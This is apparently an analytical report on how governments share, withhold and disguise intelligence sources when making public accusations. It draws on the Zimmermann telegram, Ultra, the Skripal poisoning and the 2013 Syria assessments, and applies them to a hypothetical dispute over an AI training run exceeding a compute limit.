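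The paragraphs described sleep deprivation, threats to make Mohamed "disappear" and the suffering these caused him, according to Global Issues' *The Seven Paragraphs that Shook US-UK Ties* (2010). The paragraphs named no informant. In a disputed passage, Neuberger wrote that the conduct of some MI5 officials made it harder to rely on the government's assurances about Mohamed's treatment, since MI5 had advised the minister who gave them.

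The government said the ruling upheld the control principle, according to Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed judges rule* (2010). The judges did accept that the principle was important to intelligence sharing, but they didn't let it decide the case.

Global Issues reported that American officials played down talk of lasting damage. The British government later said that the flow of sensitive material had suffered, a claim outsiders could not check. Parliament responded with the Justice and Security Act 2013, which stopped courts from ordering the disclosure of sensitive intelligence to help someone with a case elsewhere, the kind of order Mohamed had sought. The act also allowed closed hearings in civil cases, in which the government can show secret evidence to the judge but not to the other side.

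State A's allies will also consider what its courts could force it to disclose. Ally C may refuse to hand over an intercept if a chip company could sue State A over sanctions and force it to produce the intercept as evidence.

### What the rule protects and what it hides

The main argument for the third-party rule is that without it, State A would have less intelligence to release. If State A published Ally C's intercept without permission, it might persuade another state about one data centre, but Ally C might then stop sharing what it learns about others.

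But the rule also gives a veto to a partner that may have other motives. Unlike an American agency, Ally C doesn't have to give a reason for refusing, even if its real concern is that its companies sell cooling equipment to State B.

The rule can also prevent independent checks on the intelligence services. *Surveillance by intelligence services* found that the services use it to keep oversight bodies from seeing information about their work with foreign partners. Germany's government once cited its promises to a foreign service when it withheld information from a parliamentary inquiry. Germany's constitutional court, in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020*, ruled that the rule must not obstruct oversight of the foreign intelligence service. *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*, another part of the EU agency's work, describes a trend in some member states towards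 no longer treating oversight bodies as third parties. An oversight body that is not treated as a third party could tell a sceptical parliament whether it had found support for State A's claim, without publishing the evidence.

The rule can also make one source look like several. Suppose State A tells Ally C what the engineer said, without identifying him, and lets Ally C use the information. Ally C then repeats the accusation to the foreign minister who has already heard it from State A. If she treats the second accusation as independent and gives it the same weight as the first, her belief in a breach rises from 43% to 69%, although she has learned nothing new.

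American officials had a similar problem before the Iraq war. In January 2003, President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of recent Iraqi attempts to get uranium from Africa. The CIA had doubts about the claim. Six months later, Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told a parliamentary committee that the British statement relied on evidence his government hadn't shared with the United States. American analysts therefore couldn't judge whether Britain had separate evidence or another version of reports they already knew.

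Owners could reduce this problem without naming anyone. State A and Ally C could tell the minister that their accusations have a common origin, though a leak would give State B a clue.

### Strains among allies in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. According to press reports, it also told allies not to pass American intelligence to Ukraine. CBS News reported that in July the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, barred sharing intelligence about the Russia-Ukraine peace talks with any foreign government, including the other Five Eyes members. In October, the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said they had become more careful about what they shared with the United States.

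In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the story false. If CNN was right, Britain objected to how the United States would use the intelligence rather than to who would see it. An ally might likewise help State A demand an inspection but refuse if it expected State A to bomb the data centre.

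The formal American rules seem to have changed less. ODNI issued a new directive on "intelligence diplomacy" in January 2025, but Directive 403 was still dated 2013 in a July 2026 list. Much of the evidence of strain comes from anonymous officials, who are more likely to talk to reporters about a dispute than about routine cooperation. Still, State A shouldn't assume that an ally will agree just because it agreed last time.

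### When one refusal breaks the case

Suppose Ally D, not State A, had recruited the engineer. He says a single run is using the whole site. Ally C has intercepted a call in which managers say average utilization is 38%. A chip company has given State A repair records showing about 214,000 chips at the site, but the company promised its customer confidentiality. Together, these items imply that the run will have used about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP after 90 days, above the limit of 5 × 10^26.

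| Who refuses | What State A loses | What it can still show after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The chip count | About 5.9 to 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, using satellite estimates of the number of chips |
| Ally C | The utilization figure | Somewhere between 3.3 and 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP, if utilization was 20–40% |
| Ally D | The evidence that there is only one run | About 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP for the whole site, possibly split among a dozen legal runs |

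State A can manage without the company, but it needs both allies. If each has an 80% chance of agreeing and they decide independently, the chance that both agree is 64%. State A should ask them at the same time, because if each takes seven working days to reply, asking one after the other would take nearly three weeks.

State A also has to ask each ally separately, because showing Ally C the full draft would reveal Ally D's intelligence without D's permission. Each ally can therefore judge only the danger from the sentence based on its own intelligence, and State A has to check whether the sentences together would expose somebody.

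State A can often ask for permission to disclose less than it knows. It doesn't need to publish the 38% figure or mention a call. If Ally C lets it say that utilization averaged at least a third, that is enough to put the total above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, even with the lower estimate of 200,000 chips. Ally C might also allow State A to tell five named governments but not the public.

If Ally C still refuses, State A could drop the figure and accuse State B only of running a site large enough to break the limit. That may be enough to support a demand for inspection, but not to justify punishment. State A could also look for public evidence to replace the figure, but commercial heat images can't show utilization.

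The remaining option is for Ally C to release the figure itself. It could choose the wording and timing, and governments that distrust State A might take the figure more seriously from Ally C. But Ally C would also face any retaliation from State B, and it may have shared the intercept with State A to avoid making the accusation itself.

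## Hiding where the intelligence came from

Suppose Ally C lets State A publish its utilization figure as long as nobody can trace it to the intercepted call. Reporters and foreign ministers will ask where the figure came from, as they will about anything the engineer supplied. State A can refuse to answer, point to another source for the same fact, let people guess wrongly, or lie.

### Four ways to protect a source

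Say the fact is that the training run began in March, which State A knows from the engineer.

- To say nothing of the source, State A publishes the claim and declines to discuss how it knows.
- To use a second genuine source, it buys commercial heat images that show the cooling plant idle in February and busy in March, and publishes those.
- To encourage a wrong inference, it prints the claim beside a satellite picture that has no bearing on the date, so that readers assume a satellite supplied it.
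- To state a false source, its spokesman says that a satellite supplied it.

A cover story is a false or incomplete account of where information came from, given to protect the real source. State A can publish the heat images without a cover story if it truthfully says they show that the site became busy in March and doesn't falsely claim to have learned this from them.

| Practice | Protection (1 = most) | Damage if discovered (1 = least) |
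|---|---|---|
| Second genuine source | 1: State B can check it and find a full explanation for the claim | 2: some readers feel misled, but the evidence is still good |
| False source | 2: State A can invent one for any fact, but it may not survive an investigation | 4: people doubt everything else State A has said |
| Wrong inference | 3: State B may not guess as State A hopes | 3: State A told no lie, but its allies may feel tricked |
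| Silence | 4: State B considers every possible source, including the real one | 1: nobody heard anything false |

The ranking is rough. Silence may be enough to protect the engineer if 400 people know the fact, and a second genuine source often doesn't exist.

### The Zimmermann telegram

Britain used nearly all of these practices at once in 1917, when it wanted the United States to join the war against Germany. It had cut Germany's transatlantic cables in 1914. *The Zimmermann Telegram* (Bellamy, 2016) explains that President Wilson let Germany use the State Department's cable instead, on the understanding that its messages would deal only with peace terms. On 16 January, the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used that cable to send a coded proposal intended for Mexico. It proposed that if the United States entered the war, Mexico would fight on Germany's side and recover Texas,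 New Mexico and Arizona. The message passed through a relay station in England, where the British navy's codebreakers, known as Room 40, copied it and read most of it.

Britain couldn't simply hand the Zimmermann telegram to the Americans. Germany would have changed its codes if it had learned of Room 40, and the Americans would have learned that Britain was reading traffic on their cable. The historian Thomas Boghardt, quoted by The Washington Times (2012), writes that Admiral Reginald Hall, the head of naval intelligence, feared the State Department would then change its codes too. The British text also had gaps, which might have made the Americans doubt it.

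Hall's solution was to obtain a second copy of the message, which the German embassy in Washington had forwarded to Mexico City by commercial telegraph on 19 January. A British agent got this copy from the telegraph office in Mexico City. Bellamy says the agent bribed an employee. In a lecture in the Department of Defense's *Friedman Zimmermann Transcript*, the American codebreaker William Friedman quotes a more colourful account in which the employee was grateful to the British for saving his friend, a printer, from a firing squad.

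The German mission in Mexico didn't have the newer code, so the embassy in Washington had used an older one that Room 40 could read almost completely. The forwarded copy also carried a different date and heading, which would suggest to anyone comparing the versions that the leak happened between Washington and Mexico City. If Germany suspected its codes, it would probably suspect the older one, which the British were willing to sacrifice, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*.

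Britain waited to see if Germany's submarine campaign would bring the Americans into the war without the telegram. When it hadn't by late February, the foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, gave the text to the American ambassador, Walter Page. Page passed on the British explanation on 24 February in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*. He wrote that Britain had a copy of the German code and regularly obtained the embassy's telegrams to Mexico, which "were bought in Mexico". Britain had bought this one, but only after reading the message on the American cable. The claim about the code was mostly false. Friedman found that Room 40 had worked out the older code from intercepted messages, with help from a different codebook it had captured.

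The American press published the Zimmermann telegram on 1 March. Secretary of State Robert Lansing vouched for it but said that explaining how he got it would endanger lives. Some members of Congress called it a British forgery. Lansing therefore asked, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)*, that somebody at the London embassy personally decode the message, whose coded original the State Department had found at the telegraph office in Washington. The department could then say it had the note "from our own people". Edward Bell, an embassy official, decoded it with "an Admiralty official", according to Ambassador Page's covering letter, which is reproduced in DocsTeach's *Decode Worksheet for the Zimmermann Telegram*.

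This check was incomplete. The Washington copy proved that the German embassy had sent those exact groups of numbers to Mexico. But Bell relied on the British for what the numbers meant, and a forger could have invented meanings that made this one message describe a plot. Decoding dozens of other German messages with the same codebook would have ruled that out, because an invented codebook would have turned most of them into nonsense.

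Lansing had asked for the code the day before publication, saying he wanted to save time. The British replied that it would be no use to him because Germany never used it without complicated variations that only one or two experts understood. Friedman pointed out that Germany had used no such variations in this message. The British copy was full of gaps, and handing it over would have revealed that they had never captured the codebook. So the cover story also prevented the Americans from making a better check.

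Zimmermann settled the matter on 3 March by admitting that he had sent the telegram. Bellamy writes that until then many politicians and members of the public still thought it was a hoax, although *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in an NSA journal, describes the American account as widely accepted. State A shouldn't count on a similar admission, since Zimmermann could have denied everything, and Hall had put off deciding what to do in that case.

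On 4 April, two days before Congress declared war, German investigators concluded that nobody had broken their codes and that a traitor was more likely. In their report, which the NSA article reprints, they reasoned that a government with the code would have published the whole message to make it more convincing, but the published text lacked the serial number and the words "acknowledge receipt". They also took Lansing's remark about endangered lives as evidence of treason. They thought a leak in Mexico unlikely, because a later and equally sensitive telegram to the same mission had stayed secret, so they suspected about a dozen officials at the Washington embassy. The deception protected Room 40, but it put innocent people under suspicion. If State A hinted at a human source to hide an intercepted call, it could do the same to the managers' colleagues.

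### Ultra's cover and the Coventry story

In the Second World War, Britain had to hide its codebreaking for years. "Ultra" was its name for intelligence from enemy ciphers, including those of Germany's Enigma machine. In the Mediterranean, Ultra often revealed when supply ships would sail for North Africa and by what route. Before attacking, the British generally sent a reconnaissance aircraft over the ships and made sure the ships' crews could see it. They sometimes also sent aircraft to empty stretches of sea, so that their own pilots wouldn't wonder why every search succeeded.

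The aircraft did find the ships, so the sighting was a second genuine source, but the British staged it so that the enemy would draw the wrong conclusion about how the ships had been found. Needing a sighting also limited the British, because if no aircraft could fly, a commander might have to let a convoy pass or risk the secret. According to an often repeated story that is harder to confirm, the British once sank a convoy without a proper sighting, then radioed congratulations to an imaginary spy in Naples, using a cipher they expected the Germans to read.

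A much more famous story is that Winston Churchill knew Germany would bomb Coventry on 14 November 1940 and did nothing because he wanted to protect Ultra. McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces the story to three books from the 1970s, beginning with one by F. W. Winterbotham, a former air force officer. Gilbert (2008) shows that the story is wrong. On 12 November, decrypted messages revealed that a large raid was coming, but not where. Air intelligence listed five possible targets, all in or around London or on the nearby coasts. A captured German pilot had named Coventry and Birmingham, but analysts doubted him because their other information was more recent.

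Churchill was leaving for the country on the afternoon of the raid when he read the latest report. He turned back because he expected an attack on London, and spent the night on the Air Ministry roof waiting for it. Once German radio beams showed that the target was Coventry, the air force attacked the bombers' airfields and kept fighters over the city, and surrounding towns sent fire engines. The raid still killed 507 people. Gilbert, Churchill's official biographer, may have been inclined to defend him, but he relies on Air Ministry papers from that week. Coventry therefore isn't an example of a government letting a city be bombed to protect a source.

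### Parallel construction in American courts

Some American investigators use "parallel construction", which is similar to the reconnaissance flights. They learn of a crime through a secret method, find the evidence again in an ordinary way, and present the ordinary way as the start of the case. In an example from Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side*, a surveillance programme points to a driver in Dallas. A police officer follows her until she breaks a traffic rule, stops her, questions her, and later says that the investigation began with the stop.

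In one case, the Drug Enforcement Administration used wiretaps and surveillance to identify a car carrying drugs. Police then staged a ruse to get grounds for searching it, and didn't tell the judge who signed the warrant about the ruse. A federal appeals court upheld the search in 2007, according to Reason's *How Cops Hide Surveillance Snooping From Courts*.

American judges normally exclude evidence that police obtained through an illegal search. They make exceptions, such as when a later, lawful search was independent of the illegal one or when police would inevitably have found the evidence. Human Rights Watch thinks these exceptions, along with rulings that let the government hide informants' identities, are the likely legal basis for parallel construction. It objects that judges should decide whether an exception applies, and they can't if they don't know about the first search. Defendants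 can't challenge that search either, or learn of evidence in their favour, so investigators have less reason to obey the law.

A former prosecutor told Human Rights Watch that he could accept pretextual stops if they kept 100 kilograms of drugs off the street. Nobody outside the government knows how common the practice is. Human Rights Watch examined records from 95 cases, but it had searched for relevant cases, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often the practice occurs. An anonymous DEA official told Reuters in 2013 that it happens daily.

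### Whether the objection applies between states

Part of the objection applies to criminal trials but not to diplomacy. No rule requires the foreign minister to ignore evidence that State A got by breaking State B's laws. State B can't expect the protections of a criminal defendant, and most governments spy. If commercial images show the cooling plant starting up in March, they are evidence of that no matter who told State A to look.

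But the minister does need to know how State A chose the site. Suppose some sign of training in an image appears by chance at 5% of innocent sites. If State A examined 20 innocent sites independently, it would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding the sign at one or more of them. If the engineer told State A to check one particular site, the chance of a false alarm there was 5%. A minister who doesn't know about the engineer may assume State A searched until it found something, and give the image too little weight. But if State A did search 20 sites and claims to have had a tip about one, she will give it too much. Without mentioning an engineer, State A can tell her how many sites it examined and what it found at the others.

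The concern about favourable evidence also applies here. If State A replaces the engineer's report with a striking picture to hide him as the source, it may also hide his doubt about how heavily State B is using the chips.

There is also no court above the two governments, so nobody can order State A to tell the minister more. Unlike a defendant, she can refuse to act until she knows more. If State A found the evidence by spying on her ministry, as Britain had spied on the Americans, she has a direct interest in knowing that.

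### What public sources can replace

State A can often get its second source from commercial satellite pictures and public records, whereas Hall needed an agent in a telegraph office to get his second copy. Open-source researchers followed Russia's military build-up this way in early 2022, and Reuters has used published Chinese papers to report on the AI models that military researchers use.

A second source protects the engineer only if State A limits its claim to what that source supports. If the heat images show that activity rose sometime in March and State A announces that it rose on 3 March, State B will know that State A has another source. State A also has to be careful about how it gets the images. If it orders repeated pictures of one remote valley, the satellite company's staff will know which site interests it. Buying existing images of the whole region reveals less.

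Public sources can confirm the size of a data center, but they seldom show whether all its chips are working on one model. A careless job advertisement or a technician's online profile might help establish that.

There is usually no public evidence of the test result. No photograph shows that a half-trained model solved 71% of a set of hacking problems. A job advertisement for security researchers would show that State B is interested in hacking, but not that the model is good at it. If State B releases the model, anyone can test it, but by then the warning is too late. If State A falsely said that the score came from a conference slide, everyone who attended could contradict it. State A would do better to leave the score out, as the public version of its report does.

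State A can also lose access to commercial images when it needs them. In March 2025, the American government suspended Ukraine's access to images from Maxar, an American company. State A should therefore keep its own archive of images.

### Which practices survive repeated use

A cover story that is safe to use once may be risky as a regular practice. If each cover story had a 10% chance of being exposed, State A would have a 41% chance of at least one exposure after five uses and a 65% chance after ten.

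Suppose the minister discovers one. She had put the probability that State A would accuse State B if there had been no breach at 0.3, and she now raises it to 0.6. The likelihood ratio of an accusation falls from 3 to 1.5, so State A's next accusation raises her belief from 20% to 27% instead of 43%. State A's true accusations become less persuasive along with its false ones. Discovering that State A had deliberately encouraged a wrong inference could do nearly as much harm, because she may not care that every sentence was literally true.

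Genuine second sources hold up much better. If she learns years later that an engineer first pointed State A to the site, the heat images are still accurate and she can still check them. Refusing to name sources can also keep working, provided State A makes claims that events can prove right or wrong. If a government has withheld its sources in ten cases and been right in nine, she has reason to believe its eleventh claim, though a new government has no such record.

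So State A should use a second source if one exists and otherwise stay silent about where the intelligence came from. Hall's deception is a weak argument for lying, because it had to work only once, the prize was enormous, and the Americans were Britain's allies within weeks. Even then, Britain soon gave them its copy of the old code, and the missing and doubtful entries helped Friedman see through the story. If State A can't tell its close allies the truth about a source, it can at least tell them that the public explanation is incomplete.

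## Briefing allies in private after the Skripal poisoning

If State A plans to tell its allies more than it tells the public, it has to decide whom to brief first and what to ask of them. Britain faced the same decisions in March 2018, after a nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Twenty-two days after the attack, a large group of governments began expelling Russian diplomats, although Britain had published very little of its intelligence.

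### From the attack to the letter

On 4 March, Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the centre of Salisbury. They had been poisoned with a nerve agent. Skripal was a former officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia had imprisoned him for treason, and he came to Britain in a prisoner exchange in 2010. Both Skripals survived, but four months later the same nerve agent killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, according to the public inquiry's *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025).

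Government scientists at Porton Down identified the substance as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. On 12 March, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible (May (2018), in *PM Commons statement on Salisbury incident*). She gave four grounds: the laboratory's identification, Russia's past production of Novichoks and continuing ability to make them, its record of assassinations, and a British assessment that Russia saw some defectors as legitimate targets. She said that either the Russian state had carried out the attack or it had lost control of the nerve agent, and she gave Russia until the end of the next day to say which.

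Russia offered no explanation that May found credible. On 14 March, she said the Russian state was culpable and expelled 23 Russians as undeclared intelligence officers (May (2018), in *PM Commons Statement on Salisbury incident response*). She had spoken to the American, German and French leaders in the previous 24 hours. Britain was also arranging for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on these weapons, to check Porton Down's analysis.

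Mark Sedwill, Britain's national security adviser, briefed NATO's governing council on 15 March. On 19 March EU foreign ministers condemned the attack, and on 22 March EU leaders did too, according to EEAS's *Salisbury attack* (2018). Britain also approached governments individually. In the days before the expulsions, its ambassador in Vienna twice made a formal request "to encourage us to take specific measures", as Austria's foreign minister put it in The Moscow Times' *Austria Reports U.K. Pressure to Expel Russian Diplomats* (2018).

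On 26 March, 14 EU members, the United States and other allies announced together that they were expelling Russian diplomats, according to Protothema's *14 EU countries expel Russian diplomats* (2018). Jonathan Allen, a senior Foreign Office official, later said that 153 Russians were expelled from 29 countries, according to ITV News' *Vladimir Putin would have ordered Salisbury Novichok poisoning, inquiry told* (2024). A British minister put the total at "over 150" from 28 countries, according to Westminster Brief's *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry*.

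By early April, the Foreign Office had said publicly that Russia had investigated ways of delivering nerve agents within the past decade and had stockpiled small quantities of Novichoks, according to Channel 4's *Did Boris Johnson lie about Porton Down's evidence against Russia*. Britain gave a fuller account on 13 April, when it published Sedwill's *Letter from the UK National Security Adviser to the NATO Secretary General*, which Forces News' *Russia Poisoning* reprints in full. Sedwill wrote that the Russian programme began in the 2000s, trained special units to use chemical weapons, and later looked at putting nerve agents on door handles. He also wrote that GRU hackers had targeted Yulia Skripal's email accounts in 2013.

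Sedwill didn't say how Britain knew any of this. The Russian embassy dismissed his claims as "unverifiable intelligence", according to TASS's *May adviser's letter contains no proof of Russia's complicity in Skripal case*. But Russian investigators could have looked for a source among the people who knew about the door-handle tests, and there may not have been many. It isn't publicly known whether Britain lost a source.

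The door-handle claim would have been more persuasive if Britain had made it before investigators found the highest concentrations of the agent on Skripal's front door handle. Because Britain published the letter after that finding, a sceptic could suspect it of picking a detail that matched. Some allies may have heard the claim earlier in private, but no public record shows this.

### What persuaded the allies

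The letter and the OPCW's findings both came more than two weeks after the expulsions of 26 March, so neither can explain them. At the time of the expulsions, allies had four main reasons to support Britain.

| Reason | What allies had by 26 March | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory finding | Porton Down's identification, with OPCW tests under way | Who made the agent and who used it |
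| Secret intelligence | Whatever Britain had told them in private | How far they could trust sources they couldn't question |
| Russia's record | A British inquiry's finding in 2016 that Russia's security service had probably directed the murder of Alexander Litvinenko, another former Russian agent | Whether Russia was responsible this time |
| Solidarity | A request for help from an ally attacked on its own soil | Who had attacked it |

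The laboratory finding and Russia's record probably mattered more together than separately. Suppose a minister already thinks, given Russia's record, that there is a 60% chance that Russia attacked Skripal. She puts the probability that the attacker would use a Novichok at 0.2 if it was Russia and 0.01 if it was anyone else, since hardly anyone else could make one. The finding therefore has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises her belief to about 97%. With the same finding, a minister who distrusts Britain and starts at 10% ends at about 69%.

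The Carnegie Endowment's *Skripal, Putin, and Europe's Resilience* (2018) argued the day after the expulsions that governments had rallied behind Britain because they were convinced of Russia's responsibility. It's harder to say which evidence convinced them. When Allen testified to the Sturgess inquiry in 2024, he emphasized speed instead. He said Russia had "played all sorts of games" with the Litvinenko investigation and Britain was determined not to let it "string this out" again.

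The inquiry also can't show how much weight allied governments gave to the secret intelligence in March 2018. Hughes examined secret material in closed hearings and put some of his findings in a section that the public can't read. He concluded that President Putin must have authorized the attack, DW reported, but he was investigating responsibility for Sturgess's death and reached that conclusion seven years later.

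### The governments that expelled nobody

Eleven EU members had not expelled anyone by 27 March, according to EUobserver. Ireland and Belgium soon did, which left nine: Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia. Ukrinform's *Russians leave English style* gave the same number.

Austria said it was neutral and wanted to keep its channels to Russia open. Slovakia's foreign ministry told reporters that its position depended partly on how Russia responded to the EU's calls. Siddi (2018), in *How the evolving international environment affects EU member states' positions toward Russia*, lists the size of diplomatic missions among the reasons for the different responses. Russia usually expels as many diplomats as it loses, and a country with only a few in Moscow can't easily spare one. Giegold, a German member of the European Parliament, gave a harsher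 explanation in *Skripal case EU countries should commit themselves to European values*, accusing many of these countries of being under the influence of "dirty money from Russia". This was a political charge and is hard to test.

All 28 EU members, including these nine, had condemned the use of what the EU called "a Russian chemical nerve agent". So the nine may have held back mainly because of the likely consequences for themselves. If so, more intelligence would probably not have changed their minds.

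### What the laboratories could and couldn't show

The OPCW's inspectors worked in Britain from 21 to 23 March. They used official photographs to check the identities of the Skripals and a police officer who had also fallen ill, then took blood from all three. They collected their own samples from contaminated places and took portions of the British samples for comparison. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), published on 12 April, confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted its high purity.

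Britain's representative said in *OPCW Executive Council meeting* (Wilson, 2018) that two laboratories had tested the environmental samples, two others had tested the blood, and all four had found the agent. At Britain's request, every member state could read the full report. The public summary left out the chemical's name and structure, much as a tearline leaves out details that only some readers need.

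The OPCW didn't say who had made or used the agent, and Wilson acknowledged that neither its report nor Porton Down's analysis identified the country of origin. Alastair Hay, a professor who commented on the case for Channel 4, said chemists would probably have needed an earlier sample from the same facility to trace the agent. Leftover ingredients could also have narrowed the search, but the agent contained almost no impurities, which suggested that it came from a sophisticated laboratory.

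### The foreign secretary's mistake

May had chosen her words carefully on 12 March, calling the agent "of a type developed by Russia". Her foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, was less careful in an interview with the German broadcaster DW (2018) that month. To explain how Britain knew the agent came from Russia, he said that the people at Porton Down were "absolutely categorical" and that one of them had told him "there's no doubt". A Foreign Office tweet also said that Porton Down's analysis had made clear the agent was "produced in Russia".

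On 3 April, Porton Down's chief executive, Gary Aitkenhead, said that his scientists had not verified the agent's precise source. According to KCUR (2018), he added that making it was "probably only within the capabilities of a state actor" and that the government had used other sources to reach its conclusion. The Foreign Office deleted the tweet and said Johnson had only meant that the scientists were sure it was a Novichok. Channel 4 called Johnson's words sloppy at best and misleading at worst. The Russian embassy posted the old and new British statements side by side.

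Britain's case had never depended on chemistry alone, as the government pointed out in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2018). But Johnson had made an accurate laboratory finding look like a failed attempt to prove something else. Checking his speeches in advance wouldn't have prevented this, because he was answering an interviewer's question. State A's ministers should therefore rehearse the caveat about the heat image as well as the accusation. Sedwill's April letter included a similar caveat about Porton Down's analysis.

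### The vote on a joint investigation

The day after Aitkenhead's interview, Russia asked the OPCW's 41-member executive council to support a joint British-Russian investigation. It needed a two-thirds majority (Security Council Report, 2018). Six members voted in favour, 15 voted against and 17 abstained (UK government, *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW*). Two were absent and one couldn't vote. A source told Reuters that China, Azerbaijan, Sudan, Algeria and Iran supported Russia (The Moscow Times, *Russia Fails to Muster Support for Joint Inquiry Into England Spy Poisoning*, 2018).

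Johnson said the international community had stood with Britain, though only 15 members, including Britain, had voted against Russia. Russia said the abstentions suggested that many countries doubted the British accusation, according to Newser's *Russia Tries to Join Spy Poisoning Probe, Gets Rejected* (2018). Neither claim follows from the vote, because members were voting on who should investigate, not on who was guilty. A government could have believed Britain but abstained to avoid a quarrel with Russia, or doubted Britain but voted no to keep a suspect from helping to run the investigation. The Wire's *India opts to be neutral as UK and Russia continue to spar* described India's abstention as neutrality. Aitkenhead's interview may have encouraged some abstentions, but the count doesn't show whether it did.

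Russia needed 28 votes in favour, so an abstention hurt its proposal as much as a vote against. State A would benefit from a similar rule that required State B to win votes to block an inspection, because uncommitted governments could then help State A by doing nothing.

### How State A could adapt the procedure

State A should begin with a few governments that can check its claims and influence others, as Britain did with its calls to Washington, Berlin and Paris. It could show them the version of its report written for close allies, and then brief NATO in less detail. Once State A can tell hesitant governments who has already agreed to act, it could approach them one by one.

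A private briefing also needs a public statement, because a minister who has read a secret report can't quote it when her parliament asks why she acted. Nilsson notes that public disclosure can also influence opinion in partner countries, while private sharing reaches only a few officials.

Britain expelled 23 Russians and then asked other governments to expel some too, leaving the number to each of them. The average was about five per country, but the United States expelled 60 and Ireland only one. Governments could take part without agreeing on who in Moscow had given the order.

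Suppose an ally is 95% sure that the poison was a Novichok. If it was, the ally is 90% sure that the Russian state was responsible, and if both are true, 60% sure that Putin personally gave the order. The ally then puts the chance that Russia was responsible for a Novichok attack at about 86% (0.95 × 0.9), but the chance that Putin also gave the order at only about 51% (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6). If the ally won't act on a claim it considers less than 80% likely, Britain can win its support for expelling Russian diplomats, but not for a measure that depends on Putin having given the order.

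State A could likewise ask allies to agree only that the site may have broken the limit and that inspectors should see it. Each ally could add a measure of its own choosing, such as delaying a shipment of cooling pumps. State A should stop its own exports to the site first.

But a response that is easy to join may also be too weak. A Carnegie Endowment commentary argued that expelling diplomats was not a way to deal with Russia. The attack in Britain was already over, so a largely symbolic punishment still had some point. State B would still be running its chips, and expelling its diplomats would not stop it.

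### No victim and no sample

Britain's biggest advantage was that the attack happened on its own soil, so it controlled the contaminated sites and could invite inspectors to take samples. In the example, State B controls the data centre, so the state that most wants an inspection can't let inspectors in.

Salisbury also had victims whom doctors could examine, while an unfinished training run may not have hurt anyone. State A would be asking its allies to act against a danger some of them doubt exists, and it couldn't appeal to solidarity as a country under attack can.

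There is also no obvious equivalent of the blood samples. A stolen copy of the half-trained model would come closest, and allied experts could test what it can do. But they would have to trust State A's claim that it came from State B's site, and they couldn't determine from tests exactly how much computation had gone into it.

State A would also have less time than Britain had. In 22 days, the time between the poisoning and the expulsions, the example site would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly a third of the limit. If State A waited for independent confirmation, which Britain did not do, the run might finish before the confirmation arrived.

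## Publishing national assessments of the 2013 chemical attack in Syria

Five years before Britain briefed its allies about the Skripal poisoning, it joined the United States and France in making a mainly public case against the Syrian government. On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a belt of suburbs around Damascus that rebels held or contested. A year earlier, President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line". The three governments each hoped to win support for air strikes, and between 29 August and 2 September they published separate assessments blaming President Assad's forces.

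### Three documents on one attack

The Joint Intelligence Committee agrees Britain's main intelligence assessments. Its chairman, Jon Day, set out its conclusions on the attack in a letter to Prime Minister David Cameron, *Syria* (2013). The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* followed a day later. France then published a longer paper, and the BBC's *Syria conflict* compares all three.

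| | Britain, 29 August | United States, 30 August | France, 2 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three pages | Four pages and a map | Nine pages |
| Evidence described | Videos, other open sources and a "limited but growing" body of intelligence | Informants, intercepts, satellite data, 100 videos, medical and social media reports | French intelligence, 47 videos and a model of the attack's effects |
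| Confidence | Government responsibility "highly likely"; high confidence in everything except the motive | High confidence | No stated level |
| Deaths | At least 350 | 1,429 (preliminary) | At least 281, possibly 1,500 |
| Withheld | "Highly sensitive" intelligence and the name of a Syrian commander | Intelligence that Congress and allies could see | Most details of the sources and the model |

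None of the three cited laboratory tests on samples from Ghouta.

The Americans revealed the most about their sources. They wrote that Syrian chemical weapons staff had spent 18 to 21 August near a place where the government mixed sarin. They also wrote that they had intercepted a senior official who confirmed the attack and worried about what UN inspectors would find. Syria could have begun looking for the leak among the officials who had discussed the inspectors. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Syria* (2013), a reporter asked if the agencies had learned of an order to the chemical weapons staff to stop work from something other than an intercept. The officials wouldn't say, but they did say that the agencies could trace every statement in the paper to the classified assessment.

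The description of the preparations also led the chemical weapons specialist Jean Pascal Zanders to wonder, in The Trench's *We All Fall Down Part 1*, why the United States hadn't publicly warned Assad if it had seen the attack coming. A spokesman for American intelligence said that analysts had pieced the preparations together only after the attack.

Day's committee wrote that the rebels could not have carried out an attack on this scale and that there were "no plausible alternative scenarios" to government responsibility, yet it called that responsibility only "highly likely". A reader who accepted the first two claims would expect a more certain conclusion and might wonder what the committee still doubted.

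The three governments also gave different accounts of the motive. The British saw "no obvious political or military trigger", especially with UN inspectors already in Damascus. The Americans suggested that the regime was frustrated at failing to clear the suburbs, and the French suggested that it feared a rebel offensive. Cameron told Parliament that Assad was probably testing how far he could go. The Independent's *Beyond reasonable doubt?* objected that this made little sense when Assad's troops were already advancing with conventional weapons. Critics could attack Cameron's guess about the motive more easily than the physical evidence.

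### Why the death tolls differed

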